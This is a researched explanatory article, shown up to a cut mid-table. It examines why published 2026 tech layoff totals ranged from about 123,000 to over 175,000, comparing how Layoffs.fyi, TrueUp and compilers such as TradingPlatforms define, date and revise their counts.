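# Why counts of tech layoffs in 2026 ranged from 123,000 to 175,000 by August

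## What do the reported counts measure?

Nobody keeps an official worldwide tally of job cuts at technology companies, so journalists take their yearly totals from trackers, which are websites or firms that keep a running list of layoffs and add them up. In August and early September 2026, the totals in the press ranged from about 123,000 to more than 175,000. The two lowest, 123,305 and about 124,000, come from the same tracker, Layoffs.fyi, on different days. The figure of more than 175,000 comes from a count that includes more employers and more cuts.

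A layoff occurs when an employer ends a job for business reasons, not because of the worker's conduct. An announced cut is the number of jobs an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet. Trackers include both in their totals. TrueUp, a job search platform with a layoff tracker, had counted over 135,700 people by mid-May, and CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) describes them as "either laid off or part of announced cuts". Layoffs.fyi also adds entries based on company announcements alone.

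Each entry is a layoff event, meaning one round of cuts by one employer on one date. A company can have several events, so counts of events and counts of companies are not comparable. Layoffs.fyi, for example, lists more than 4,400 events at more than 2,900 companies since March 2020. Press reports on Layoffs.fyi usually give the number of companies, while IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) reports TrueUp's tally as 171 events affecting 59,121 people in less than three months. The year-to-date count is the sum of all entries from 1 January to a stated day.

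### The figures side by side

Trackers change from day to day, so each press figure is the number a tracker showed when a reporter copied it, and other outlets then repeat that figure. Notebookcheck's *Tech layoffs in 2026 have already surpassed last year's total* (2026) put Layoffs.fyi at more than 124,000 for the first seven months of the year. Dexter (2026), in *ИИ забирает работу?* ("Is AI taking jobs?"), repeated that figure on the Russian site iXBT on 2 August. IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) gave 125,759 for the period from 1 January to 6 August. A week later the count was 126,305, which the Chinese site ITHome took from the American site Futurism and the portal 凤凰网 republished as *截至今年8月，科技行业裁员12.6万人已超去年全年* (2026). TechTarget's *AI, economic pressures and other causes of Big Tech layoffs* (2026) gave a total of 127,180 late in August. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026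 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) gave 123,305 on 2 September, lower than all the earlier figures.

A higher figure, 163,427, comes from TradingPlatforms, a British firm that connects customers with brokers. The Indian news agency IANS reported it in *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026). TradingPlatforms compiled the total from other organizations' lists, so it is not an independent check on the trackers. HR Dive (2026) lists the sources for an earlier edition, from June: TrueUp, the news site TechCrunch, Layoffs.fyi itself, and several databases of WARN notices, the advance notices of large layoffs that US law requires from many employers. The highest figure is in the headline of Hindustan Times' *Over 175,000 tech jobs cut in 2026* (2026).

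| Year-to-date count | Date (2026) | Publisher | Underlying tracker | Companies or events | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 124,000 | 2 August | Dexter | Layoffs.fyi | not given | worldwide |
| 125,759 | 6 August | IBTimes UK | Layoffs.fyi | 264 companies | worldwide |
| 126,305 | about 13 August | 凤凰网 | Layoffs.fyi | not given | worldwide |
| 127,180 | late August | TechTarget | Layoffs.fyi | 284 companies | worldwide |
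| 123,305 | 2 September | Free Press Journal | Layoffs.fyi | 289 companies | worldwide |
| 128,536 | 10 September | – | Layoffs.fyi | not given | worldwide |
| 163,427 | 8 August | IANS | TradingPlatforms (compilation) | not given | worldwide |
| 174,721 | August | – | TrueUp | not given | worldwide |
| over 175,000 | 1 September | Hindustan Times | not named in the headline | not given | not stated |

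A dash marks a figure attributed only to the tracker, with no supporting article, so those two rows deserve a little more caution than the rest. The closest comparison for 128,536 is Business Today's *Over 6,300 jobs gone in just days* (2026), which reported "nearly" 130,000 on 3 September. That figure is similar but slightly higher, even though it is from a week earlier.

TrueUp's 174,721 has better support, which comes by accident from a company blog post. *Tech is shedding jobs faster than last year* (2026), published in mid-August by .TECH, which sells web addresses, gives Layoffs.fyi's count as 126,488 and then a pace of 763 people a day. But 126,488 people over the 229 days from 1 January to 17 August is only about 552 a day, while TrueUp's 174,721 over the same period is 763. The post's pace for 2025, 674 a day, also matches TrueUp's total for that year, which IBTimes UK gives as 245,953.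 Layoffs.fyi's total of 122,606 would be 336 a day. The post does not tell readers that its count and its pace come from different trackers.

Differences in date explain little of the spread. The Layoffs.fyi snapshots in the table from 2 August to 2 September all lie within about 3,900 of each other. The drop at the end is odd, since a running total can fall only if someone revises entries already on the list. The figures from IBTimes UK and IANS are only two days apart but differ by 37,668. The Hindustan Times number can't be a Layoffs.fyi reading, because it is almost 48,000 above the highest figure that tracker is known to have shown by then. The closest match to the Hindustan Times number is TrueUp's total.

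The gap must come from what each count includes, because geography doesn't explain it. In late July, PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026) put the year's cuts at American tech companies at close to 140,000. A week later, Layoffs.fyi had counted about 124,000 worldwide, a smaller total despite its wider coverage.

### Four choices behind every total

Anyone who keeps a list of tech layoffs has to decide which employers are tech companies, which departures are layoffs, which date to use when assigning a layoff to a year, and which source to believe when figures conflict.

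The first decision is easy for software makers but harder for General Motors, which makes cars but appears in a CFO Brew article on tech layoffs because it cut hundreds of IT jobs. Amazon is on everyone's list, but many of its employees pack boxes. *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026) describes Amazon cuts that include a WARN notice for a logistics site. Counting by employer would include the cuts at that site and exclude GM's IT cuts, while counting by occupation would do the reverse. The trackers define tech broadly in any case. The Layoffs.fyi entries that Free Press Journal lists include Lucid Motors, which builds electric cars, and Zomato, which delivers restaurant food. TradingPlatforms has a category for e-commerce and marketplaces, with 22,633 cuts by 8 August.

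It is equally unclear which departures count as layoffs. In April 2026 Microsoft opened a "voluntary retirement program", in effect a buyout, aimed at 7% of its US workforce, as IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts* (2026) reports. A tracker could exclude people who accept such an offer because they agreed to go, or include them because the company made the offer to shrink its payroll before turning to compulsory layoffs. Some employers give one number for both groups, so anyone counting only compulsory layoffs would have to guess. For example, IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) reports that the chipmaker STMicroelectronics included voluntary departures in a reduction of 5,000 over three years. Headlines often obscure the distinction too. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) gives a total from October of 196,000 workers "affected",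 which can mean both people who have left and people who are still employed.

A count for 2026 also depends on how each cut is dated. A large cut has at least three dates (the announcement, the formal notice and the last day of work), and they can fall in different years. Late in 2025, a comment under IEEE ComSoc's article said Amazon planned to cut 30,000 employees. The cuts came in rounds, one in October 2025 and another in January 2026, and LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs* (2026) lists the January round at 16,000. Dating the cuts by round splits them between two years, while dating them by the original plan would put them all in 2025. Oracle disclosed a reduction of 21,000, but Abdullahi (2026), writing in June 2026 in *2026 Layoffs Tracker*, notes that the number covers 12 months. Part of that period falls in 2025, and the total doesn't show how many of the jobs were cut before 2026.

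Oracle is also the best example of conflicting sources. LatestLY reported 30,000 job cuts there in spring, TradingPlatforms listed 25,254 by August, and Free Press Journal cited a Layoffs.fyi figure of close to 21,000 on 2 September. The gap of about 9,000 between the highest and lowest figures is more than twice the change in Layoffs.fyi's entire total over August. When sources conflict, Tech Layoff Watch, a small tracker, notes the discrepancy and prefers the more conservative or official figure. Layoffs.fyi excludes rumours and unverified reports, and accepts that its total is probably too low as a result. A compiler more worried about undercounting than overcounting could reasonably prefer the higher figure.

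An invented company, Marlow, can illustrate how the decisions combine. Marlow builds farm machinery and sells the software that steers it. On 15 December 2025 it announces that it will cut 1,000 jobs, 600 in its software division and 400 in its factories. A newspaper obtains an internal list of 1,200 names. All the affected staff leave on 1 March 2026, including 150 software staff who accept a buyout.

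- The first list-keeper regards Marlow as a tech company, includes the buyouts, uses the day people leave, and trusts the internal list because it is the more detailed document. Marlow adds 1,200 to the total for 2026.
- The second regards only the software division as tech and leaves out the buyouts, since those people chose to go. She also uses the leaving date, but takes the company's own number. That gives 600 minus 150, so 450 in 2026.
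- The third accepts the company's number and counts all 1,000 jobs, but enters them on the day of the announcement. They belong to 2025, and Marlow adds nothing to 2026.

So the same cut adds 1,200, 450 or 0 to the 2026 total, and none of the three counts is wrong. The third also adds 1,000 to the 2025 total. The choice of date can therefore change the comparison between two years even when everyone agrees on how many people lost their jobs.

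### Why there is no official count

A statistics office could settle all four questions for its own country by setting the definitions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures layoffs every month in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, but it sorts them into broad sectors that don't include "tech". Many tech jobs fall under professional and business services, alongside jobs at law firms, accountants and temp agencies. Employers in that sector laid off 527,000 people in March 2026, according to survey figures in CFO Brew. That is about three times the highest tech total published for the first eight months of the year, so the sector figure is of little use for tracking layoffs at software companies.

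WARN notices come closer to a public list, since they give employers' names and numbers of workers, but they report planned layoffs. A small site that collects the notices explains in *What we do* that employers sometimes amend or withdraw them, and that the number of people who lose their jobs may be higher or lower than the number on the form. Many forms also lack a standard industry code, so the site assigns industries by matching company names. It warns that this can misclassify diversified firms and subsidiaries in a different business from their parent. Anyone counting tech layoffs from these notices must therefore still make the first of the four choices, deciding employer by employer what counts as tech.

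The notices also cover only the United States. Other countries have their own rules on what employers must report and when, and no international body combines the results under a shared definition of a tech company, so private trackers compile the counts. Most of the figures in the table come from Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, a project that Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, began in 2020. He still asks visitors to the site to report anything missing.

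## How does Layoffs.fyi count, and why did its total fall in August?

Roger Lee started Layoffs.fyi in March 2020 to help people who had lost tech jobs in the pandemic find companies that were hiring. He still maintains the list. When Slate interviewed him in January 2023, he was adding entries every day from news reports and press releases, and had read more than 1,000 articles about tech layoffs. The totals that newspapers quote therefore depend largely on his reading and judgement.

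### How a layoff gets on the list

Layoffs.fyi accepts a layoff if the media have reported it, the company has announced it, or Lee has verified it in some other way. Every entry links to its source. The site also keeps a separate list of cuts that companies or the press attribute to AI. *AI Layoffs Tracker* gives the company, number of employees, percentage, date and source for each cut.

The number and the percentage need separate columns because employers often publish only one of them. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), an automatically generated report, extracted 143 layoff events from the tracker's company pages. In 46 of them, almost a third, it found only a percentage or no figure. Lucid Motors, for instance, is listed with a 12% cut but no number of people laid off. This share is rough because the software covered only some of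 the companies and may have missed some figures.

Lee has published no rule for such cases. If he leaves the number blank, as the Lucid entry suggests he does, even a large cut adds nothing to the total.

Layoffs.fyi may have treated PayPal differently. In May the company announced that it would cut about 20% of its staff, more than 4,500 jobs, over two to three years, according to 李's *超12万人被裁！AI“血洗”科技圈* (2026) ("Over 120,000 laid off"). By September, Layoffs.fyi listed 4,760 PayPal cuts in 2026, according to Business Standard's *From Oracle to Amazon* (2026). That is exactly 20% of 23,800, so Lee or a reporter he relied on may have multiplied the percentage by a headcount. The entry also seems to count all the planned cuts in 2026, although some of those people may keep their jobs until 2028.

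Some of the tracker's biggest entries match falls in headcount from annual reports. Dell's workforce shrank from 108,000 to about 97,000 in its last financial year, and the tracker lists 11,000 layoffs at Dell. Oracle's shrank from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the 12 months to the end of May, and the tracker lists 21,000. These falls are net changes, which aren't the same as layoffs. A company that lays off 25,000 people and hires 4,000 reports a fall of 21,000, and so does a company that lays off nobody but doesn't replace 21,000 people who quit. Together, the two entries make up about a quarter of the tracker's total for 2026.

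Layoffs.fyi's published method doesn't explain what Lee does when an entry turns out to be too high, or whether he announces corrections.

### Which companies, and which of their staff

Layoffs.fyi's list has broadened since July 2022, when Axios' *Sign of the times* (2022) described it as covering startups and tech companies that had recently gone public. The 2026 entries include ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, and Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telephone network equipment founded in the nineteenth century. They also include Lucid Motors, Zomato with 250 cuts, and Uber, which plans to eliminate about 3,300 jobs.

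Lee told Slate that there is "no strict definition" of a tech company. He counts any company that sells software and usually counts one that has raised venture capital, but he said he might change his mind. This loose rule is workable for a list meant to help people find jobs, but it makes years harder to compare, because the total can grow when Lee counts more kinds of companies as tech.

Layoffs.fyi counts at least some non-technical staff. Uber's 3,300 cuts are "corporate positions", and Business Standard reports that the company wants to remove layers of management and consolidate teams. Keenable also found an entry for TikTok's cuts among content moderators in Britain. The AI list has no column for occupation, and Lee's published method doesn't limit the count to engineers or any other occupation. The site's "tech employees" are best read as employees of tech companies.

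Press reports sometimes give the label a narrower meaning than the data support. For example, an article carried by 凤凰网 described the tracker's 2025 total as jobs for highly skilled professionals. It is unclear whether the list includes warehouse workers or delivery staff. No published rule excludes them, so it probably depends on whether the employer or the news report included them in its number.

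### The total from June to September

The known readings for the summer run as follows.

| Date (2026) | People | Companies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 121,516 | 202 | 李 |
| 2 August | over 124,000 | – | Dexter |
| 6 August | 125,759 | 264 | IBTimes UK |
| about 13 August | 126,305 | – | 凤凰网 |
| about 17 August | 126,488 | – | .TECH |
| late August | 127,180 | 284 | TechTarget |
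| 2 September | 123,305 | 289 | Free Press Journal |
| 10 September | 128,536 | 299 | Business Standard |

Between about 13 August and 2 September the total fell by 3,000, from 126,305 to 123,305. Two facts suggest this wasn't a typing error, even though only one digit differs. The total had kept rising after 13 August, and the drop from the late August reading is 3,875, which isn't a round number. Free Press Journal also put 2026 ahead of 2025 by 699 cuts, which is correct for 123,305, so any typing error would have had to happen before the newspaper did that subtraction.

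The Free Press Journal probably didn't copy an old figure. A total of 123,305 would fit a date in July, but 289 companies is more than in any earlier reading, and the site displays the two numbers side by side. Old figures do get reported as current. On 2 September, the same day as the newspaper's article, Keenable gave 115,430 people at 152 companies as the live total. The tracker had been well past both numbers by 26 June, so Keenable's reading was more than two months old.

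The September figures also suggest that the drop was real. Uber's 3,300 cuts were the largest announced in the first ten days of the month. Without them, the total on 10 September would have been 125,236, lower than all four readings from 6 August to late August. This assumes Lee had added Uber's cuts by then, which is likely given how much the total had risen since 2 September.

Business Standard puts all tech cuts in those ten days at more than 6,300. Subtracting them leaves about 122,200 for the end of August, which is close to the total of 123,305 two days later. I put less weight on this second calculation because the 6,300 may include local cuts made under plans that the tracker had already counted, such as PayPal's 220 cuts in India.

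Layoffs.fyi probably made other downward revisions over the summer besides the one in August. Microsoft announced about 4,800 cuts in July, which is the tracker's entire figure for the company this year. Together, Microsoft and Uber account for 8,100 cuts between 26 June and 10 September. The tracker's total rose by only 7,020 over the same eleven weeks, even though it added 97 companies, so it must have removed some cuts it had previously counted.

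Part of this seems to have happened before August. Adding Microsoft's 4,800 to the June total gives 126,316, which is already more than the tracker showed on 6 August, even without the cuts at other companies added in between. The tracker's total for 2025 also shrank during those weeks, from 124,636 to 122,606, even though its number of companies rose from 276 to 278.

### What could have come off the list

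No published explanation identifies the entry or entries behind the August drop. Saved copies of the site are little help because the totals load when someone opens the page, so a copy can have the labels without the numbers. The readings still rule out some possibilities.

The 2026 total may have fallen because Lee moved a large cut to 2025, for example after learning that most of the people had left before January. That would have raised the 2025 total by the same amount, but the 2025 total was 122,606 on 6 August, 2 September and 10 September.

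Oracle's layoffs in India probably don't explain the drop of exactly 3,000, because whatever Lee removed had most likely been on the list since before 6 August. The size fits, since Free Press Journal reported about 3,000 layoffs there. Lee could have entered them as a new event and then deleted them on realizing that the company's 21,000 already covered them. But the tracker's total grew by only 1,421 between 6 August and late August, so he can't have added 3,000 in that period unless he also removed something else. If he had added the Indian cuts after the late August reading and then removed them, the total would have returned to about 127,180 and not fallen below it.

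He also probably did not remove many companies, since the number of companies rose by five. He could have lowered the figure for one large layoff or deleted a duplicate event at a company with several, neither of which would change the number of companies. Duplicates are possible because Amazon has five events on the list in 2026 and Meta has had several rounds.

Oracle's figure is the most plausible one to have been lowered, because press estimates of its cuts were well above 21,000. If the tracker had used the 25,254 that TradingPlatforms listed on 8 August, switching to 21,000 would have removed 4,254 people, slightly more than the net drop. New cuts elsewhere could account for the difference. But Oracle's annual report came out in June, and it isn't clear why Lee would have waited until the end of August to use it. Several smaller corrections would explain the drop equally well.

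### Which way the errors run

Small private companies are the obvious source of the undercount that Lee admits to, since they seldom announce layoffs and reporters rarely ask about them. But layoffs at large companies can be missed too. Google has never published a total for its recent cuts, which it has made through performance reviews, voluntary departures and reorganizations. Outside estimates for 2026 range from 1,500 to more than 3,000 engineers. Microsoft didn't disclose how many people its spring buyout would affect. In China, rumours of mass layoffs at ByteDance, Alibaba and Meituan spread on social media in June, and a tracker that excludes rumours must omit them even if some are true.

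Counts for large layoffs that do make the news can instead be too high. Reporters often rely on leaks or analysts' estimates before the company publishes anything, and later articles tend to repeat the early number. *2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (Semjonova, 2026) still gave 30,000 for Oracle on 6 August, more than six weeks after the company's annual report. A tracker that enters an early estimate that is too high will have to lower its total later, whereas adding a missed layoff at a small company can only raise it.

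Five companies (Oracle, Amazon, Dell, Meta and Microsoft) accounted for 64,467 of the 123,305 layoffs counted as of 2 September, or 52%. The other 284 companies averaged about 207 each. A correction that lowers one large entry by a fifth can therefore cancel out the layoffs at twenty companies with that average.

Such corrections can also overturn conclusions that reporters draw from the list. In August, IBTimes UK calculated that employers had laid off an average of 476 people each in 2026, up from 441 in 2025, and concluded that fewer companies were cutting jobs but their cuts were bigger. By 2 September, the 2026 average had dropped to 427, and the tracker listed more companies for 2026 than for all of 2025.

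## Where does the figure of over 175,000 come from?

The figure most likely comes from TrueUp, although Hindustan Times didn't name a tracker in its headline of 1 September 2026 or in the summary beneath it. The size and timing of the figures suggest TrueUp, and its readings before and after that date support this.

### Matching the headline to a tracker

AlgeriaTech (2026), a technology news site, reported TrueUp's August count as 520 layoff events affecting 174,721 people, or 787 people a day. The article doesn't date the count, but dividing 174,721 by 787 gives 222 days, which points to 10 August, the 222nd day of the year. Gonzales reported a total of 196,349 by 23 October. TrueUp's count must have passed 175,000 between those two dates, and the Hindustan Times headline was published in that period.

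TrueUp's total was plausibly just above 175,000 on 1 September, because its growth was probably uneven. The total rose by 21,628 in those 74 days, about 292 a day. At a steady rate it would have been near 181,000 on 1 September, and an editor would more naturally have written "over 180,000". But the pace in .TECH's post implies that the total was still about 174,721 on 17 August, so TrueUp seems to have added almost nobody in the week after 10 August. Other cuts came after the headline, including Uber's 3,300 in September and rounds at eBay, Netflix and Electronic Arts in October.

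The other possible source is TradingPlatforms, which had counted 164,864 layoffs by 12 August. Its count would have had to rise by more than 500 a day to pass 175,000 by 1 September, but it had been rising by about 266 a day since early July. TrueUp's count had to rise by only 279 people in three weeks to pass the same mark.

If the number is TrueUp's, the word "cut" in the headline is too strong, because the total includes announced cuts.

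### What TrueUp counts

TrueUp is a job listings business. Its launch text on Product Hunt's *TrueUp Tech Job Marketplace* advertised more than 360,000 openings at "top startups, unicorns, and big tech" (unicorns are private companies worth at least a billion dollars). Its layoff tracker may cover a wider range of employers than its listings. The October cuts that Gonzales mentions were at an online marketplace, a streaming service and a video game maker, so TrueUp applies the term "tech company" at least as loosely as Roger Lee does at Layoffs.fyi.

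TrueUp's total, like that of Layoffs.fyi, includes employees of tech companies whatever work they do. TrueUp describes its audience as engineers, designers and product managers, but also marketers, salespeople and account managers.

TrueUp also seems to accept estimates. CFO Brew reported in May that TrueUp's count for March was almost 50,000, largely because of a 30,000-job layoff at Oracle. Oracle's annual report didn't come out until June, so the 30,000 must have come from press reports or analysts. It isn't clear whether TrueUp later lowered the entry, or how it treats repeated reports of one layoff, for example when a newspaper reports a plan in March and the company confirms part of it in May.

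TrueUp's older figures change less than those of Layoffs.fyi. In March, Index.dev (2026), a firm that helps employers hire engineers, gave totals of 245,953 people in 783 events for 2025 and 51,330 people in 132 events for 2026 so far. The 2025 number exactly matches TrueUp's. Index.dev gave the 2026 pace as 870 people a day, which implies that its count ran to the end of February. Two months later, subtracting CFO Brew's figures for March, April and the first half of May from the year's total left about 51,000 for January and February, almost the same number. TrueUp's 2025 pace was still 674 a day in August, so the total can't have changed by more than a few hundred, whereas Layoffs.fyi took about 2,000 people off its 2025 total over the summer. TrueUp's totals may be stable because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it seldom goes back to look for them.

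The table compares the two trackers' rules, with gaps where the evidence runs out.

| | TrueUp | Layoffs.fyi |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | a job search company | Roger Lee, a startup founder |
| Employers | tech companies, including marketplaces, streaming and games | any company that sells software, and usually any with venture capital |
| Jobs | not only technical ones | not only technical ones |
| Announced cuts | included | included |
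| Estimates | apparently included | included if the media report them; rumours excluded |
| Repeated reports of one cut | unclear | unclear, though each entry links to a source |
| Total for 2025 | 245,953 | 122,606 |
| Total in early August 2026 | 174,721 (520 events) | 125,759 (264 companies) |

TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi have nearly the same stated rules, but their August totals differ by about 49,000. Oracle would account for only 9,000 of that, even if TrueUp still listed 30,000 layoffs there in August and Layoffs.fyi listed 21,000. Most of the rest must come from employers or layoff rounds that only TrueUp lists, or from other companies for which it uses a higher number.

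Layoffs.fyi's stated aim puts accuracy ahead of completeness, while TrueUp's is to bring into the open topics that "companies might avoid talking about". TrueUp's aim doesn't specify how it counts layoffs, but a tracker with that aim would probably be quicker to list a layoff that the employer hasn't confirmed.

Adding a fixed percentage to one tracker's total doesn't reliably give the other's. TrueUp's total was twice that of Layoffs.fyi for 2025, but only 39% higher in early August 2026. The ratio should have changed less if TrueUp simply covered a wider but stable set of employers. Lee's broadening list could explain part of the change, and so could a few very large layoffs in 2025 that TrueUp counted and Lee didn't.

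### One firm behind five summer totals

Several totals between 153,965 and 164,864 appeared in July and August under the names of different news outlets. They all come from TradingPlatforms' compilation, a count assembled from several trackers, news reports and official notices. TradingPlatforms issued a new edition every week or two.

| Counted to (2026) | Layoffs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| end of March | over 80,000 | IANS |
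| 2 July | 153,965 | Dayanand |
| about 16 July | 156,975 | Oman Observer |
| late July | 160,377 | Oman Observer |
| about 8 August | 163,427 | IANS |
| 12 August | 164,864 | ITEdgeNews |

The first row is from IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026). The third is from Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026), which describes 156,975 as the total for the first half of the year. That can't be right if TradingPlatforms had counted only 153,965 by 2 July, as Dayanand reports. The article also gives a year-end estimate of 290,842, which is exactly what 156,975 layoffs in the 197 days to 16 July would come to over a full year.

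ITEdgeNews (2026), an African technology news site, only reported the last total in the table, which it credits to TradingPlatforms, but the figure sometimes circulates as a separate count by the site. The article quotes TradingPlatforms' analyst, Stanislava Savisheva, who also comments on the July total in Dayanand's article and on the 163,427 in IANS. The last two editions are therefore versions of the same list from a few days apart.

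ITEdgeNews also reports that 133,853 of the 164,864 layoffs, or 81.2%, were at companies with headquarters in the United States. This is easy to misread as the share of layoffs that happened there. Cognizant, an IT services company based in New Jersey, is cutting up to 15,000 jobs, all of which count as American, but Dayanand expects India to bear the largest share because most of the company's staff work there. Similarly, the roughly 400 jobs cut by OpenText, a Canadian software company, count as Canadian, though few were in Canada.

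TradingPlatforms' definition of tech is broad too. An earlier article on ITEdgeNews (2026) breaks down the 163,427 layoffs by industry, with cloud software first at 37,492 and enterprise software fifth at 13,308. The top five add up to 103,781. The other 59,646 must come from at least five more industries, because each had fewer layoffs than enterprise software.

### RationalFX's earlier tallies

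RationalFX, a financial services firm, has published similar compilations since at least 2025. Dynamic Business' *The staggering numbers* (2025) reported one of 90,471 layoffs and listed its sources as WARN notices, Layoffs.fyi, TechCrunch and TrueUp. In October 2025, IEEE ComSoc reported a tally of 184,000 that uses the same four sources, so it is probably part of the same series.

RationalFX's totals for early 2026 were lower than TrueUp's. Angel One's *Global Tech Jobs Layoffs Surpass 30,000 Mark* (2026) gave RationalFX's count as 30,700 and Layoffs.fyi's as 25,694. It presented the 30,700 as covering the first two months of the year, but it was published on 14 February. By 20 March RationalFX's tally had passed 45,000, according to LatestLY. TrueUp's had already reached 51,330 three weeks earlier.

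The US share of RationalFX's count fell from just over 80% to 68% between those two editions because cuts outside the US more than doubled, from about 6,000 to about 14,000, while US cuts grew by a quarter. Early in a year, a few large layoffs can change this share a lot.

### Why the compilations can't confirm TrueUp

TrueUp's August total of 174,721 and TradingPlatforms' total of 163,427 are not independent counts. ITEdgeNews names TrueUp first among the sources for TradingPlatforms' research, ahead of TechCrunch and state WARN filings. If TrueUp enters a layoff that never happened, TradingPlatforms may well copy it, so the similarity of the two totals doesn't show that either is accurate.

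TradingPlatforms compares its own count for 2026 with TrueUp's rounded total of 246,000 layoffs in 2025. Because its 2026 count has been running about 10,000 below TrueUp's, this comparison makes 2026 look slightly milder relative to 2025 than TrueUp's own data would.

A list that contained everything in TrueUp plus extra layoffs from other sources would have a higher total than TrueUp's, but both compilers' totals are lower. They must leave out some of TrueUp's entries or use lower numbers for some companies. Oracle may be one of these, since TradingPlatforms lists 25,754 where TrueUp had 30,000 in the spring. TradingPlatforms describes its list as "confirmed layoffs", but it can't be applying that standard very strictly. According to Dayanand, the July edition listed about 5,500 for Microsoft before the company had confirmed a number. Microsoft then announced about 4,800.

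The compilations have also drawn on Layoffs.fyi, and their totals fall between its total and TrueUp's, as a selective mixture of the two would. Their position is not evidence that the true number of layoffs is between those totals.

AlgeriaTech calls TrueUp "a second independent tracker" beside Layoffs.fyi. This is partly justified, since neither tracker is known to copy the other. But both rely on company announcements and press reports, so an inflated estimate repeated by newspapers can enter both lists. Comparing the trackers is therefore a fair way to check their selection and arithmetic, but a poor way to check the reporting they rely on.

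### How a cut gets counted twice

Anyone who merges several lists has to recognize when two entries describe the same layoff. This is difficult with news reports and WARN notices because they divide layoffs up differently. The WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of major layoffs and closures, as Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs* (2026) explains. A company typically announces one worldwide number, but its WARN notices go to state labor departments, often site by site.

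WARNTracker's *Get Amazon layoff data*, for example, has at least 67 lines. One is for 390 people in Stockton, California, another for 55 warehouse workers in New Jersey, and another for two remote workers. A line for an air cargo hub in Kansas doesn't include the number of workers. It can also be unclear which year a layoff belongs to. Amazon's notice for 90 people in Ohio has a first date of November 2023 and a second of January 2024, and the site files it under 2023.

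Suppose Marlow, the invented maker of farm machinery, announces 1,000 cuts and TrueUp lists them. Three of its American sites then file notices for 300, 150 and 50 people. Those 500 are part of the 1,000, but the sites don't have to say so on the forms, which may carry the name of a subsidiary. A compiler who mistakes them for new cuts will record 1,500 instead of 1,000.

Deleting every notice from a company already on the list would also be wrong. Amazon's notice for about 600 people at its logistics site in Homestead, Florida, covers additional layoffs, because the 16,000 jobs the company cut in January were corporate ones. Westfield's *The Layoffs List of 2026* (2026) also includes May cuts in Amazon's Selling Partner Services team, which could be a new round or a late part of the January plan.

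TradingPlatforms' figure for Oracle may contain this kind of overlap. ITEdgeNews explains the 25,754 as 21,000 positions plus "another 4,000 or so" that Oracle cut afterwards. The 21,000 is the fall in headcount up to the end of May, and TradingPlatforms already had the full 25,754 on 2 July. If the two parts don't overlap, Oracle laid off about 4,750 people in roughly a month. Dayanand calls June "more modest" and mentions only one recent Oracle round, of around 600 people in Romania. Some of the 4,750 probably left before June and so were also counted in the 21,000. The higher number could also be right, since a net fall in headcount can understate layoffs.

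Double counting can't be inflating TradingPlatforms' total by much unless the firm also omits many of the layoffs that TrueUp lists.

### Who publishes the counts

All these publishers sell something other than layoff statistics. TrueUp hosts its layoff tracker alongside job boards and links for employers who want to hire or sponsor. TradingPlatforms and RationalFX are finance companies. Index.dev follows its introduction to the layoff numbers with an invitation to "strengthen your engineering team amid industry layoffs". Even Layoffs.fyi links to a site with salary data.

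A layoff count is cheap publicity for such firms, since newspapers will quote it and name the company. This gives TradingPlatforms a reason to publish often and to prefer large numbers. It published five totals in six weeks, each of which could lead to a new headline. But its totals are lower than TrueUp's, so it evidently doesn't use the largest one available. It also posts its list of companies on Google Drive, where anyone can check the entries.

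## Which companies, jobs and dates make up the gap?

Of the August totals, TradingPlatforms' 163,427 and Layoffs.fyi's 125,759 are the easiest to compare, because they are only two days apart and the press has reported the largest entries in each. They differ by 37,668.

Oracle and Cognizant seem to explain a large part of the gap. TradingPlatforms counted 25,254 layoffs at Oracle, according to IANS, while Layoffs.fyi counted 21,000. TradingPlatforms also counted 15,000 at Cognizant, which isn't among the six largest entries on Layoffs.fyi. The sixth is PayPal, with 4,760, so Layoffs.fyi can have at most that many for Cognizant and may not list it at all. Together, the differences at the two companies account for 14,494 to 19,254 layoffs, or 38% to 51% of the gap.

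Dell has the opposite effect, because Layoffs.fyi lists 11,000 layoffs there and TradingPlatforms seems to leave out most or all of them. Oman Observer's *Tech layoffs at 93,000 in 4 months of 2026* (2026) reports that in early May TradingPlatforms ranked Meta third with 10,400, behind Amazon and Oracle. An entry of 11,000 would have put Dell ahead of Meta. Dell was also missing from the top five that Dayanand reported for 2 July, when Microsoft was fifth with about 5,500. TradingPlatforms probably didn't add the 11,000 later, since its total rose by only 9,462 between 2 July and 8 August.

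| Company | TradingPlatforms | Layoffs.fyi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 25,254 | 21,000 | +4,254 |
| Cognizant | 15,000 | 0 to 4,760 | +10,240 to +15,000 |
| Microsoft | about 5,500 | 4,800 | about +700 |
| Meta | 10,400 | 10,400 | 0 |
| Amazon | 17,094 | 17,267 | −173 |
| Dell | 0 to 5,500 | 11,000 | −11,000 to −5,500 |

Business Standard reported the Layoffs.fyi figures for 10 September, and the TradingPlatforms figures come from editions between 2 July and 8 August, so small differences may only reflect the dates. Oracle's 25,254 may also be slightly out of date, because the editions just before and after the edition with that figure had 25,754.

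With Dell included, the six companies account for between 4,021 and 14,281 layoffs in the gap, or 11% to 38%. If Layoffs.fyi has no entry for Cognizant and TradingPlatforms has none for Dell, they account for 8,781, or 23%. The rest of the gap, almost 29,000 layoffs, must then come from smaller entries. Outside these six companies, TradingPlatforms would have about 90,200 layoffs and Layoffs.fyi about 61,300.

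### When the gap opened

In spring there was almost no gap between these two counts.

| Date (2026) | Layoffs.fyi | TradingPlatforms | TrueUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of March | 81,747 | 80,117 | about 101,000 |
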